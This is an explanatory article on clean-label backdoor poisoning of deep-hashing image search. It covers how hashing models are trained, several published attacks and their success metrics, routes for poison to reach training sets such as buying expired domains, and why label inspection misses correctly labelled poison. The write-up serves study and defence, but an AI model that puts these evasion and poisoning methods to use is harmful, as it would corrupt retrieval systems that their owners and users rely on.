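# Clean-label backdoor poisoning of deep hashing image retrieval

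## How hashing-based image search works and how its training data can be poisoned

Deep hashing is a way to search a large image collection by what the pictures show. A neural network turns each image into a short string of binary values, called its hash code, and the system answers a query image by returning the stored images whose codes differ least from the query's. The codes take little storage and a computer can compare them in bulk, so deep hashing is used for face recognition, speech identification and video analysis.

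The network learns which images belong together from a training set of labelled examples, so someone who can alter part of that set can change what the search returns long afterwards. In clean-label backdoor poisoning, the attacker alters a small number of training images but leaves every label correct. The trained system then behaves normally unless a query image carries a particular mark, in which case it returns images of a class the attacker chose. *Backdoor Attack on Hash-based Image Retrieval via Clean-label Data Poisoning* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2021) and *BadHash* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describe early attacks of this kind on deep hashing.

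### From an image to a ranked list

Designers of a hashing model usually start from a network that already classifies photographs and replace its last layer with a "hash layer" of K outputs. Each output is a real number, such as 0.8 or −1.3. The sign function turns each positive output into +1 and any other output into −1. If H(x) stands for the network's K outputs for an image x, the hash code is c = sign(H(x)). Experiments in this field mostly use codes of 16 to 64 bits.

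The Hamming distance d between two codes is the number of positions in which they differ. It follows from the inner product of the codes, c·c′, which multiplies them position by position and adds up the results. Every position where the codes agree contributes +1 and every position where they differ contributes −1, so c·c′ = (K − d) − d = K − 2d, and therefore

d = (K − c·c′)/2.

In this example, each code has 8 bits, written + for +1 and − for −1. A user submits a photograph of a cat, and the database holds four images.

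| Image | Hash code | Inner product with query | Hamming distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query (cat) | + + − + − − + − | | | |
| A (cat) | + + − + − − + + | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| B (cat) | + − − + − + + − | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C (dog) | + + + − − + + + | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| D (truck) | − − + − + − − + | −6 | 7 | 4 |

The system returns the images in the order A, B, C, D, or returns only the first few. Eight-bit codes allow only nine distances, so a real collection would produce many ties. Longer codes separate the images more finely.

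*A Survey on Deep Hashing Methods* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes hash code ranking, in which the system compares the query's code with every stored code and sorts the results by Hamming distance. It also describes hash table lookup, in which the system groups images into buckets by code and opens only the buckets at or near the query's code. With 64-bit codes, there are 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081 codes within distance 2 of a query, however large the database grows. A second stage often re-sorts the shortlist by the network's real-valued outputs, which hold more detail than their signs. *Deep Cauchy Hashing for Hamming Space Retrieval* (Cao, Long and colleagues, 2018) described lookup followed by re-sorting as common practice in large online search engines. The papers on poisoning describe the simpler method, hash code ranking.

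### How training arranges the codes

An untrained network would scatter images of cats and trucks across the space of codes in no useful order. Supervised training uses the labels to define which images should have similar codes. Two training images form a similar pair if they share at least one label and a dissimilar pair otherwise. A loss function measures how badly the current codes fit those pairs, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it, which pulls similar pairs together in Hamming distance and pushes dissimilar pairs apart. This pairwise training only requires the codes of cats to agree with one another and differ from the codes of everything else, without prescribing a particular code for cats.

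The sign function interferes with training, which relies on gradients to measure how much the loss would change if a weight changed slightly. Moving an output from 0.80 to 0.81 leaves the code at +1, so the sign function's gradient is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. Designers therefore use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, during training because it rises smoothly from −1 to +1 and has a nonzero gradient everywhere. After training, they switch back to the sign function to produce binary codes.

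The attack papers train their victim models with four named methods, besides a plain pairwise loss. In the oldest, HashNet, Cao, Long and colleagues (2017), in *HashNet*, sharpened the substitute function in stages, using tanh(βz) with a larger β each time. For an output of 0.5, β = 1 gives 0.46 and β = 10 gives 0.9999, which is the sign function for practical purposes. The HashNet loss for a pair of images i and j is

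w [log(1 + exp(α h·h′)) − α s h·h′],

where h and h′ are the two codes, s is 1 for a similar pair and 0 for a dissimilar one, and α sets how steeply the loss responds. For a similar pair the loss shrinks as the inner product rises; for a dissimilar pair it shrinks as the inner product falls. The weight w compensates for the scarcity of similar pairs. In a collection with 100 classes, dissimilar pairs outnumber similar ones by roughly 100 to 1, and without the weight they would dominate training.

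Deep Cauchy Hashing (DCH) changes how HashNet calculates the probability that two images are similar from the distance d between their codes. With 64-bit codes and α = 0.1, HashNet gives two images at distance 20 a probability of about 0.92, so if they are similar, training does little to bring their codes closer. DCH uses the formula γ/(γ + d) instead. At γ = 2, it gives the same pair a probability of about 0.09, and the loss stays large until the codes nearly coincide. Cao and colleagues designed DCH for table lookup, which finds similar images only if their codes are within distance 2 of the query's code.

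Central Similarity Quantization, or CSQ, drops the pairs. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Central Similarity Quantization for Efficient Image and Video Retrieval*, fix a "hash centre" for every class before training begins and then pull each image's code towards the centre of its class. They take the centres from the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows differ in exactly half their positions. When the number of classes or the code length rules that out, they draw random bits, which also puts two centres K/2 apart on average. An image with several labels gets a centre of its own, decided bit by bit by a majority vote among the centres of its classes. (Yuan and colleagues write codes with 0 and 1 in place of −1 and +1, which alters nothing of substance.)

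The fourth method is the deep polarized network (DPN). *Deep Polarized Network for Supervised Learning of Accurate Binary Hashing Codes* (2020) also starts from a preset code for each class, and its experiments indicate that random codes work well enough. The loss adds up a separate penalty for each output. The penalty is zero if the output has the right sign and a size of at least m, where m is 1 or more, and otherwise grows with the shortfall. Since a wrong sign always adds at least 1, the total is never smaller than the Hamming distance between the image's code and its class code, so driving the loss down also drives the distance down.

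Gao and colleagues attack models trained with HashNet and DCH, which both use a pairwise loss. Hu and colleagues use HashNet and CSQ, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use CSQ and DPN in *Clean Image May be Dangerous*. No training method appears in all three sets of experiments, so their figures are hard to compare directly.

### Backdoors, clean labels and dirty labels

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and that appears only when a query contains a trigger, which may be a visible patch in a corner of the image or a faint pattern spread across it. The target class is the class whose images the attacker wants the system to return. In Gao and colleagues' example of a product search, ordinary photographs bring up the right products, but a photograph with the trigger brings up advertisements for a product the attacker chose. In the 8-bit example above, an attacker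 whose target class was "truck" would need the cat photograph with the trigger added to receive a code close to that of image D.

Dirty-label poisoning, which some papers call a poison-label attack, creates such a link directly. The attacker pastes the trigger onto images of cats, dogs and houses, labels them all "truck", and adds them to the training set. Since the trigger is the only thing these images have in common, the network learns to associate it with trucks. The attack's weakness is that anyone who looks at the images can see that the labels are wrong.

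In clean-label poisoning, every label still matches its picture. The poisoned training set combines untouched images with altered ones that keep their original labels, so an altered picture of a truck is still labeled "truck". Hu and colleagues define their attack, BadHash, as clean-label in this sense, but Li and colleagues class it as dirty-label and changed the labels when they ran it for comparison.

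The poison rate is the share of the whole training set that the attacker has altered. It can be misleading for clean-label attacks because all the altered images are in one class. If a training set of 10,000 images is divided equally among 100 classes, 60 poisoned images are 0.6 percent of the training set but 60 percent of the target class. The share of the target class that is poisoned is called the within-class poison rate.

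Poisoning can work without a trigger. PADHASH, an attack by Li and colleagues, makes the model respond wrongly to unaltered photographs that the attacker chose beforehand.

An older line of attack leaves the model alone and works on the query. An adversarial query is an ordinary photograph with a small calculated disturbance δ, limited to a size ε at every pixel so that people do not notice it. In the untargeted version the attacker looks for the δ that moves the photograph's code as far as possible from where it was:

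maximise d(F(x + δ), F(x)), with no pixel changed by more than ε,

where F(x) is the code that the model assigns to image x. In the targeted version the attacker minimises the distance between F(x + δ) and an anchor code that represents the target class. Either way the calculation uses tanh for the altered image's code, for the same reason that training does.

The difference matters for defence. An adversarial query exploits weaknesses that even a model trained on clean data has, and the attacker has to work out the disturbance using that model or a good imitation of it. A poisoner acts before the model is trained, and the fault ends up in the network's weights. The owner can therefore inspect every query from trusted users, find nothing wrong, and still be running a compromised system. However, the poisoner needs access to the training data, which an attacker using adversarial queries does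 not.

### How altered images could reach a training set

The attack papers mostly assume this route. Gao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the victim model's architecture, has access to the training data and can modify a small portion of it, but does not control training. Hu and colleagues let the attacker insert a small portion of images without knowing the architecture. Li and colleagues limit the poison to less than 1 percent of the dataset. All three groups poison public benchmark datasets themselves, so their results show what the poison does once it is in the training data, but not how an attacker would get it there.

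Many large datasets of scraped images are distributed as lists of web addresses, each with a caption or class label, and every new user downloads the pictures afresh. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examines what happens when the domains behind those addresses expire. It found that popular datasets include domains with little or no quality control, and that an outsider can buy domains that lapsed months ago and so control "a modest fraction of the entire dataset". It also checked whether anyone was already exploiting this weakness and reported that nobody was.

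Buying expired domains suits clean-label poisoning fairly well. The dataset's list fixes each label, but the domain's new owner chooses which picture to serve, so an attacker can serve a subtly altered copy of the original and the label will still be correct. Inspecting the labels when the dataset was compiled doesn't prevent this, because the inspectors saw the original file. However, the 2023 findings concern image-text collections, not the training sets of hashing models. A buyer also gets only the pictures that the expired domain used to host. These may include few images of the class the attacker wants, and a clean-label attack needs many images in one class.

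Retraining gives an attacker a second way to poison the data. A search service keeps adding images to its database, so a model trained on last year's collection gradually becomes less accurate. Li and colleagues assume that the attack happens when the owner retrains the model after adding many new images. If some of those images came from users, an attacker could upload poisoned ones. This is plausible for a shop or a photo-sharing site, but Li and colleagues do not demonstrate it on a working service. User behaviour can also affect the labels, since the HashNet and DCH papers both note that similarity labels can come from records of which results people clicked. Manipulating those clicks would falsify the labels, however, so it would not be a clean-label attack.

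Researchers disagree about how easily an outsider can access the training data. Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue in *DarkHash* that privacy rules and property rights often prevent attackers from accessing training images, especially face collections. Their own attack doesn't need the original training set. The attacker downloads a trained hashing model from a sharing platform, adds a backdoor by training it further on unrelated public images, and uploads it for others to use. Their objection to data poisoning is plausible for an organisation that trains on closely held private photographs, but much less so for one that trains on scraped images or customer uploads.

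### Why a whole list is harder to control than a single label

Backdoor attacks were first developed for image classifiers, and Hu and colleagues explain why they tend to fail when applied unchanged to hashing. A classifier divides its feature space, the space of the network's internal outputs, into regions and assigns one label to each. In a backdoored classifier, images with the trigger typically form their own cluster, away from the genuine images of the target class, and the classifier learns to give that cluster the target label too. This is enough for classification, but a retrieval system returns the images nearest to the query instead of assigning a label. The images nearest to an isolated cluster of triggered images may belong to any class, so the query's code has to land inside the target class's cluster.

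A small calculation shows how classification and retrieval differ under attack. Suppose that codes have 16 bits, the "cat" and "truck" centres are 8 bits apart, and every stored image lies within 2 bits of its class centre. A triggered photograph of a cat receives a code 3 bits from the truck centre and 5 from the cat centre. A classifier that picks the nearest centre would label it "truck", so the attack would succeed. In retrieval, truck images can lie 1 to 5 bits from the query and cat images 3 to 7, so the ranked list would mix the two, with cats at distance 3 ahead of trucks at distance 4 or 5. Table lookup within distance 2 would return only the few trucks in that range. If the query were 5 bits from the truck centre, lookup would return no trucks.

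Hu and colleagues illustrate the point with a plot of hash codes from two poisoned models. The first was poisoned with an earlier clean-label attack designed for classifiers. Its target class was "spider", but bird photographs with the trigger stayed roughly among the other birds. In the second model, poisoned with BadHash, the triggered images mixed with genuine images of the target class. A two-dimensional plot of a few classes cannot establish a general rule, but the reasoning does not depend on the plot. Zhou and colleagues also require all the top results, not only the first, to belong to the target class, and they add a term to their training objective that moves neighbouring triggered images towards the target together.

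Hu and colleagues' averages only partly support their claim that the attack works better overall against CSQ than against HashNet because CSQ produces denser clusters. Dense clusters could help because a query that lands in one would have only target images around it. The measure is t-MAP, which rises towards 1 as images of the target class fill the top of the results. With 64-bit codes on ImageNet, where each picture has one label, the attack averages 0.889 against CSQ and 0.862 against HashNet. On MS-COCO, whose everyday scenes have several labels each, it averages 0.554 against CSQ and 0.814 against HashNet. CSQ's voted centres may partly explain the lower score on MS-COCO. A street scene with a car and a dog gets a different centre from one with a car and a bicycle, so the images that contain a car have no single cluster for the query to land in.

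## How the damage is measured

Most experiments in this field score an attack with t-MAP, an adaptation of mean average precision (MAP). MAP is the standard measure of how well a search system ranks relevant images first. Both metrics are calculated from average precision, which scores a single query.

To calculate average precision, an evaluator goes down the ranked list and stops at each relevant image. At each stop the evaluator notes the precision, which is the share of the images so far that are relevant. Average precision is the mean of those values. For a list of N results,

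AP = (1/R) × [P(1)·rel(1) + P(2)·rel(2) + … + P(N)·rel(N)],

where rel(k) is 1 if the image at rank k is relevant and 0 otherwise, P(k) is the precision over the first k images, and R is the number of relevant images in the list.

Suppose that a photograph of a cat, with the trigger added, brings back three cats and two trucks in the order below.

| Rank | Image | Precision, counting cats as relevant | Precision, counting trucks as relevant |
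|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 1/1 | |
| 2 | truck | | 1/2 |
| 3 | cat | 2/3 | |
| 4 | cat | 3/4 | |
| 5 | truck | | 2/5 |
| Average precision | | 0.81 | 0.45 |

MAP is the mean of average precision over all queries. *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defined t-MAP for adversarial queries by replacing the query's own label with the target label. If the attacker wants trucks, the list above counts as 0.45 in the average instead of 0.81. Backdoor papers later adopted t-MAP.

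A backdoor experiment needs both the MAP for ordinary queries and the t-MAP for queries with the trigger. The MAP should stay close to that of a clean model so that the owner doesn't notice the attack. But a steady MAP does not prove that ordinary searches are unharmed. With 100 classes and equal numbers of queries for each, average precision for the target class could fall from 0.80 to 0.20 and the overall MAP would drop by only 0.006.

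Evaluators usually score only the top of the list. Bai and colleagues use the first 1,000 results on ImageNet and the first 5,000 on NUS-WIDE, a collection of web photographs with several labels each. Hu and colleagues use the first 1,000. The score then depends on what R counts. A list with one truck at rank 1 and no others scores the maximum of 1 for trucks if R counts only the relevant images above the cut-off, but close to zero if R counts every truck in the database.

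An attack's t-MAP can exceed the model's own MAP. In Bai and colleagues' 64-bit experiment on ImageNet, ordinary queries had a MAP of 70.1 percent and adversarial queries had a t-MAP of 82.1 percent. This can happen because ordinary queries include photographs whose codes are far from those of their own class, whereas the attack steers every query towards a code that represents the target class well.

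Ties between images at the same Hamming distance add some uncertainty to these scores. *Hashing as Tie-Aware Learning to Rank* (2017) found that evaluations of hashing usually ignored how systems break ties, which makes comparisons ambiguous. In the example above, if the first cat and the first truck tie, the system could list the truck first, which would raise the score for trucks from 0.45 to 0.70 without any change in the hash codes. The 2017 paper proposes averaging the score over every order of the tied images, which gives 0.575 here. *DSCH-Loss* (2026) reports that this correction makes little difference if the evaluator shuffles the database beforehand. But if the database is stored class by class, a system that breaks ties by storage order would favour the same classes in every search, and a target class stored early would get a higher t-MAP than it deserves.

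### PADHASH's success rate

To evaluate PADHASH, Li and colleagues count a query as successful if more than 30 percent of the top 40 results (at least 13 images) belong to the target class. The attack success rate is the share of queries that succeed.

This rule ignores the order of the results, so it can contradict average precision. If trucks fill only the first 12 of 40 places, average precision over those 40 results is 1, but the query fails. If trucks fill only the last 13 places, average precision is about 0.20, but the query succeeds.

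A reader cannot calculate the overall success rate from the overall t-MAP, or the reverse. If every triggered query returns a truck at every second rank, starting at rank 2, the t-MAP is 0.5 and the success rate is 100 percent. If half the queries return only trucks and the other half return none, the t-MAP is still 0.5 but the success rate is 50 percent.

Li and colleagues also tested thresholds stricter than 30 percent. Raising the threshold to 90 percent lowers the success rate from 67.6 to 53.2 percent against CSQ, and from 81.4 to 74.2 percent against DPN. Most of the queries that succeeded at 30 percent therefore returned almost only images from the target class.

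### What a clean model already scores

An unattacked model still returns some images of the target class. In a database with 100 classes of equal size, about 1 percent of a random list belongs to any given class. The share is much higher when images carry several labels. With unaltered queries, Bai and colleagues measured a t-MAP of 1.4 to 3.8 percent on ImageNet and 36 to 39 percent on NUS-WIDE.

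Gao and colleagues tested CIBA, their clean-label attack, and report results for each target label. The table shows t-MAP in percent on MS-COCO with 48-bit codes. "Trigger only" means that the poisoned images carried the trigger but not the perturbation that CIBA adds. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Target label | Clean model | Trigger only | CIBA | CIBA's gain over clean model |
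|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and Skis | 77.44 | 73.05 | 90.66 | 13.22 |
| Person and Surfboard | 39.25 | 53.46 | 86.60 | 47.35 |
| Clock | 5.29 | 18.38 | 51.73 | 46.44 |
| Giraffe | 2.79 | 13.06 | 47.11 | 44.32 |
| Train | 2.93 | 13.54 | 41.55 | 38.62 |

CIBA raised the score above the clean model's by nearly three times as much for "Train" as for "Person and Skis", even though "Train" had its lowest final score and "Person and Skis" its highest. The trigger-only attack on "Person and Skis" scored 73 percent, but this high score does not indicate success, because the clean model scored 77. The clean model's scores were by far the highest for the two labels that include people, probably because people appear in so many of the photographs.

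The clean models also score surprisingly high on ImageNet, where each image has one label. Gao and colleagues report 9.4 to 38.6 percent, depending on the target, well above the range Bai and colleagues measured with unaltered queries. The trigger is probably the reason. CIBA optimises its trigger patch on a clean model to move any image's code towards the target class, so the patch can work as an adversarial patch even without poisoning.

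BadNets, a 2017 attack that pastes a fixed patch onto training images, scored 1.3 percent with "yurt" as the target and every label correct, while the clean model scored 9.4 percent for the same class. The effect of the poisoning is therefore best measured as the gain over a clean model that receives the same triggered queries.

Success rates also have to be compared with a baseline, the rate measured on a model that has not been attacked. On single-label datasets, Li and colleagues found baselines of 0.6 to 1.9 percent. On MS-COCO they also tested an attack that adds a false label to some pictures without changing the pictures themselves. With the threshold lowered to 10 percent, this attack had a success rate of 16.8 percent against CSQ, whether they poisoned 2 percent of the training set, 0.1 percent or none of it. The attack therefore had no effect, which would not have been clear without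 the result for zero poisoning. At the usual 30 percent threshold, the baseline was 0.6 percent.

The score also depends on when the target class is chosen. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot name a target class in advance. They run 100 test images through the backdoored model, use the top result of each to identify the target class, and then calculate t-MAP. Choosing the class after seeing the retrieval results favours a high score, so a fair baseline would choose it the same way on a clean model.

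### Poison rate and within-class poison rate

If a training set has C classes of equal size, the within-class poison rate of a clean-label attack is C times its overall poison rate. The table applies this to the datasets that Gao et al. and Li et al. describe. The within-class rates are calculated, as are PADHASH's class sizes, which assume equal classes.

| Attack and dataset | Poisoned images | Training images | Images per class | Within-class poison rate |
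|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIBA, ImageNet | 60 | about 10,000 | 100 | 60% |
| CIBA, Places365 | 60 | about 10,000 | 250 | 24% |
| PADHASH, ImageNet100 | 65 | 130,000 | 1,300 | 5% |
| PADHASH, ImageNet1000 mini | 50 | 100,000 | 100 | 50% |
| PADHASH, CIFAR10 | 100 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 2% |

Gao and colleagues also test CIBA on ImageNet with an attacker who does not know the victim's architecture. For this test, they raise the number of poisoned images to 90, which is 90 percent of the class. They give no class sizes for MS-COCO, so the poisoning rate there is unknown.

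The two PADHASH experiments on ImageNet images both have a poison rate of 0.05 percent, but their within-class rates differ by a factor of ten. The 50 poisoned images in ImageNet1000 mini are 0.05 percent of its 100,000 training images. Li and colleagues describe the CIFAR10 experiment inconsistently. They give a poison rate of 0.25 percent, which would imply 40,000 training images and a within-class rate of 2.5 percent, but they also say the training set has 50,000 images.

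Hu and colleagues say only that BadHash poisons less than 1 percent of the training set. In a training set with 100 classes of equal size, that could mean a few images or almost a whole class.

The within-class poisoning rate is a better guide to how hard an attack would be in practice, because an attacker would need to control the source of most of a class's images to alter 60 percent of them. The rate also matters for defence, because a detector that assumes most of a class is clean may fail when most of it is poisoned.

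Class size partly explains why clean-label attacks have lower poison rates than dirty-label attacks. An attacker who alters existing images and keeps their labels can poison only the target class, which makes up 1 percent of a training set with 100 equal classes. A dirty-label attacker can use images from any class, so experimenters can set the poison rate at 5 percent. A clean-label attack's low poison rate therefore partly reflects this limit, not only the attack's efficiency.

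### Scores for how visible the changes are

An attack that people can see in the training images is easier to stop, so the papers also measure how far a poisoned image departs from the original. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared change per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE).

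A smaller change to an image gives a lower MSE and a higher PSNR. PSNR is calculated from MSE, so good values for both count as only one piece of evidence.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares patterns instead of separate pixels. For two matching patches x and y,

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)],

where μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The score for a whole image is normally the average over many small patches, and identical images score 1.

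All of these scores average over the image, so they register a small, obvious mark poorly. For their BadNets comparison, Hu and colleagues pasted a white square, 18 pixels wide, into the corner of ImageNet pictures. The square is easy to see, but the pictures still had an SSIM of 0.999, compared with 0.988 for BadHash, whose changes are faint and spread across the image. BadHash did better on MSE and PSNR.

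The scores also depend on which changes the evaluator includes. For CIBA on ImageNet, Gao and colleagues report an MSE of 1.95, which corresponds to a typical change of about 1.4 brightness levels, and a PSNR of 45.2 decibels. They compare the original with an image that has only the faint perturbation and not the trigger, a patch 24 pixels wide in the bottom right corner. PADHASH has no patch, so its scores cover the whole alteration. Its PSNR ranges from 29 to 37 decibels and its SSIM from 0.90 to 0.94. Its perturbation is therefore stronger than CIBA's, although the patch in CIBA's finished images is more conspicuous.

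### Why the figures for BadNets disagree

Several groups have used BadNets for comparison because it is well known. The table lists three results on 100-class ImageNet subsets. In each case, the experimenters gave the poisoned images false labels.

| Experiment | Hashing model | Poison rate | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | CSQ, 64 bits | 5% | t-MAP | 51.7% |
| Gao and colleagues | pairwise loss, 48 bits | 5% | t-MAP | 99.8% |
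| Li and colleagues | CSQ, 64 bits | 0.5% | success rate | 88.0% |

The 88.0 percent is on a different scale from the other two. The poison rates are also misleading because the training sets differ in size. In Li and colleagues' set of 130,000 images, 0.5 percent is 650 images, while 5 percent of Gao and colleagues' 10,000 is only 500. The number of poisoned images strongly affects BadNets, whose success rate in Li and colleagues' experiment was just 1.1 percent when 0.1 percent of the images, or 130, were poisoned.

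The two t-MAP figures are harder to reconcile because they use the same measure, nominal poison rate and kind of labels. The experiments differ in their hashing methods and code lengths, and no test isolates the effect of either. The target class could also account for much of the gap. In Gao and colleagues' trigger-only attack on ImageNet, changing only the target from "yurt" to "tennis ball" raised the t-MAP from 33.7 to 88.6 percent.

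Zhou and colleagues also tested BadNets on the Pascal VOC dataset, where the choice of network had a large effect on t-MAP. With HashNet, t-MAP was 51.6 percent for a model built on AlexNet and 74.3 percent for one built on VGG19. Replacing HashNet with CSQ changed t-MAP by less than 7 points on each of the three networks they tried.

Comparing attacks within a single experiment avoids most of these problems, but the result still depends on how well the experimenters set up the older attack. Hu and colleagues found that BadHash, with a t-MAP of 91.2 percent, clearly beat BadNets. However, their BadNets model was far weaker than the one Gao and colleagues trained at the same poison rate, so this weak baseline may explain as much of the size of BadHash's lead as the attack itself does.

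## Why correctly labelled poison passes a label check

False labels make a backdoor much easier to plant. In the ImageNet tests by Gao and colleagues, BadNets worked almost perfectly with false labels and failed with correct ones, although the falsely labelled training set also held about eight times as many poisoned images. False labels alone do not guarantee success, since three other attacks designed for classifiers had a t-MAP of only 6 to 21 percent with false labels and the same 5 percent poison rate. An attacker who keeps the labels correct gives up the advantage of false labels to get past label inspection, in which a person or a program checks whether a label fits its image.

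### What each kind of inspection compares

In the simplest inspection, a person looks at an image and decides whether its label names what the image shows. Checking every image in a large training set this way is usually too expensive, so people may check only a random sample or the images a program has flagged.

To measure agreement between annotators, the dataset's owner has several people label each image independently and compares their answers. If nine out of ten people answer "yurt", the label is probably right, but if the answers split between "yurt" and "tent", the image is ambiguous and its label is doubtful. The CIFAR-10H dataset provides such answers for images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) points out that most datasets have nothing similar.

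A program checks each label by comparing it with a neural network's prediction. The best-known method, *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019), splits the dataset into four parts and trains four networks, leaving out a different part each time. Each image gets its predicted probabilities from the network that did not train on it, so that network cannot have memorised the image's label.

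The method next calculates a threshold for every class. If p_j(x) is the predicted probability that image x belongs to class j, then

t_j = the average of p_j(x) over all images labelled j.

An image labelled i counts as a likely error if its probability for some other class j reaches that class's threshold, t_j. If the image reaches the thresholds of several classes, the method picks the most probable of them. Separate thresholds compensate for networks that are more confident about some classes than others.

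Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for "bird" and 0.7 for "yurt". A photograph of a bird labelled "yurt" gets a probability of 0.9 for "bird" and 0.02 for "yurt", so the program flags it. A blurred photograph of a yurt gets 0.4 for "yurt" and 0.3 for "bird". It reaches neither threshold, so the program doesn't flag it. Other versions of confident learning rank the images by the probability of their given label and remove the lowest, so they could remove the blurred photograph too.

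Many other programs also work from a network's output and the given label. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) compared a range of them on image and tabular data in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, and none was best everywhere. The most reliable one averaged the network's predictions over all of training, then measured how far the highest-scoring other class was above the given label.

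Confident learning has had mixed results in recent tests on real label errors. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.967 to 0.998 in its main comparison on CIFAR images. The AUC is the chance that a wrongly labelled image gets a more suspicious score than a correctly labelled one, so the method ranked the images very well. It was less good at counting the errors, with estimates from 70 to 101 percent of the true number.

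Results on scanned documents were much worse. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) checked confident learning against a review of 40,000 pages, in which 11.8 percent of the labels were wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated between 2.0 and 6.0 percent, depending on the network, and found less than a quarter of the bad labels at its default settings. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) also found that confident learning missed many mislabelled images, particularly when label errors had made the network less accurate.

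One likely reason is that Northcutt and colleagues assume the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, so that every leopard is equally likely to be labelled "jaguar". *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) argues that this assumption often fails in practice because some images are harder to label than others. In the 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10, the errors confident learning found also did not match the ones people recognised.

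These weaknesses mean that some dirty-label poison could survive an inspection. Clean-label poison would survive even if the inspection worked perfectly.

### The argument

Let v(x) be what image x visibly shows, and let y be its label. A label inspection compares the two and gives a result R(v(x), y), which is either "fits" or "does not fit". Clean-label poisoning replaces x with an altered image x′ that still shows the same thing, so v(x′) = v(x), and leaves y as it was. Therefore

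R(v(x′), y) = R(v(x), y).

A poisoned image gets the same result in a label check as the untouched image would have, usually that the label fits. If the original label was wrong, the check may catch the image, but only because of that error.

A dirty-label attack changes y, so a photograph of a bird with the label "yurt" gets the result "does not fit".

Checking the labels more carefully would not help. Pickler and colleagues define the "clean" part of a dataset as the images whose given label equals the true label. Clean-label poison fits that definition, so even a label-checking program that made no mistakes would keep every poisoned image. If the owner threw away the labels and asked ten new annotators to start again, they would still label the altered yurts "yurt".

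The argument requires an alteration weak enough that the person or program inspecting the image still assigns it to the same class. It also requires that the inspection check only whether the label fits. Northcutt and colleagues build a related condition into their method by assuming that each image is "observed and error-free" and that only its label can be wrong.

### The 2019 attack that kept its labels

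The idea of a backdoor with correct labels comes from image classification. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) first showed how easily an owner could find mislabelled poison images. They put 100 of these images into the CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000, then trained a classifier on only 1,024 images known to be clean and used it to calculate a loss for every image in the poisoned set. The loss is high when the classifier gives an image's label a low probability.

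Among the 300 images with the highest loss, about 20 were poisoned. A random sample of 300 would contain 0.6 poisoned images on average, so the simple classifier made the search more than 30 times as efficient. The other 80 or so poisoned images ranked lower, but an owner who sees 20 obviously mislabelled pictures with the same black-and-white pattern in the corner would have good reason to search for the rest.

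Turner and colleagues next tried putting the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class, but this mostly failed. Even when they poisoned 25 percent of the target class, or 1,250 images, the attack's success rate exceeded 50 percent for only one of the ten classes. (For a classifier, the success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is added.) A network can recognise an ordinary picture of a dog from the dog, so it tends to learn little from a pattern in the corner.

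Their solution was to make the poisoned pictures harder to recognise before adding the trigger, which they tried in two ways. One used a generative model to shift each picture slightly towards another class. The other added an adversarial perturbation, a small calculated change that raises the loss of a separately trained classifier. Neither method changes the label. Because the network can no longer rely on the picture's ordinary features, it learns to rely on the trigger.

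The adversarial version worked better. With 75 poisoned images (1.5 percent of the target class and 0.15 percent of the training set), its success rate exceeded 50 percent for half of the classes. Without perturbations, the attack was ineffective with fewer than 300 images. Accuracy on ordinary test images did not noticeably change unless the whole target class was poisoned. The network then relied so completely on the trigger that it misclassified every ordinary image of that class.

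Stronger perturbations made the attack more successful but also made the labels less plausible, since a picture of a dog looks less like a dog the more it is perturbed. Turner and colleagues therefore limited the strength to a level at which every image they inspected still matched its label. This is the best evidence in the 2019 experiments that the poison would pass a human label check, but it is fairly weak because they inspected the images themselves, did not report how many they looked at, and did not ask independent annotators to label them.

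In a 2022 comparison, Hu and colleagues tried this attack on a hashing model trained with CSQ. It had a t-MAP of 61.3 percent on ImageNet and 38.3 percent on MS-COCO, compared with 91.2 and 77.1 percent for BadHash. It also altered the images more, with a mean squared error of 230 on ImageNet versus 3.5 for BadHash. An error of 230 corresponds to a typical change of about 15 brightness levels per pixel, which a person might well notice even if the label still fits.

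### What a person may notice besides the label

A person checking labels can also notice visible changes to the images. CIBA puts the same opaque patch on every poisoned image. In Gao and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, that patch appears on 60 of the target class's 100 images.

Viewing the training set class by class should expose CIBA in its standard form quite quickly, even though every label is correct. Ten images from the target class will include about six with patches. A random sample of 100 images from the full set of about 10,000 has a 45 percent chance of including at least one patch, and a single patch could pass for a logo or a damaged file.

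An attacker can make the patch partly transparent in the training images and use the fully visible patch only in later queries. Gao and colleagues tested this with "yurt" as the target class, 48-bit codes, and several strengths of CIBA's perturbation, which moves the poisoned images away from their class and from one another. The table shows t-MAP in percent. The last column is t-MAP minus the 9.4 percent that a clean model scored for the same target.

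| Opacity of the patch in training | Patch only | Best result with perturbation | Best result's gain over clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33.7 | 66.8 | 57.4 |
| 80% | 35.5 | 61.4 | 52.0 |
| 60% | 37.3 | 63.6 | 54.2 |
| 40% | 34.0 | 41.2 | 31.8 |
| 20% | 14.0 | 16.6 | 7.2 |

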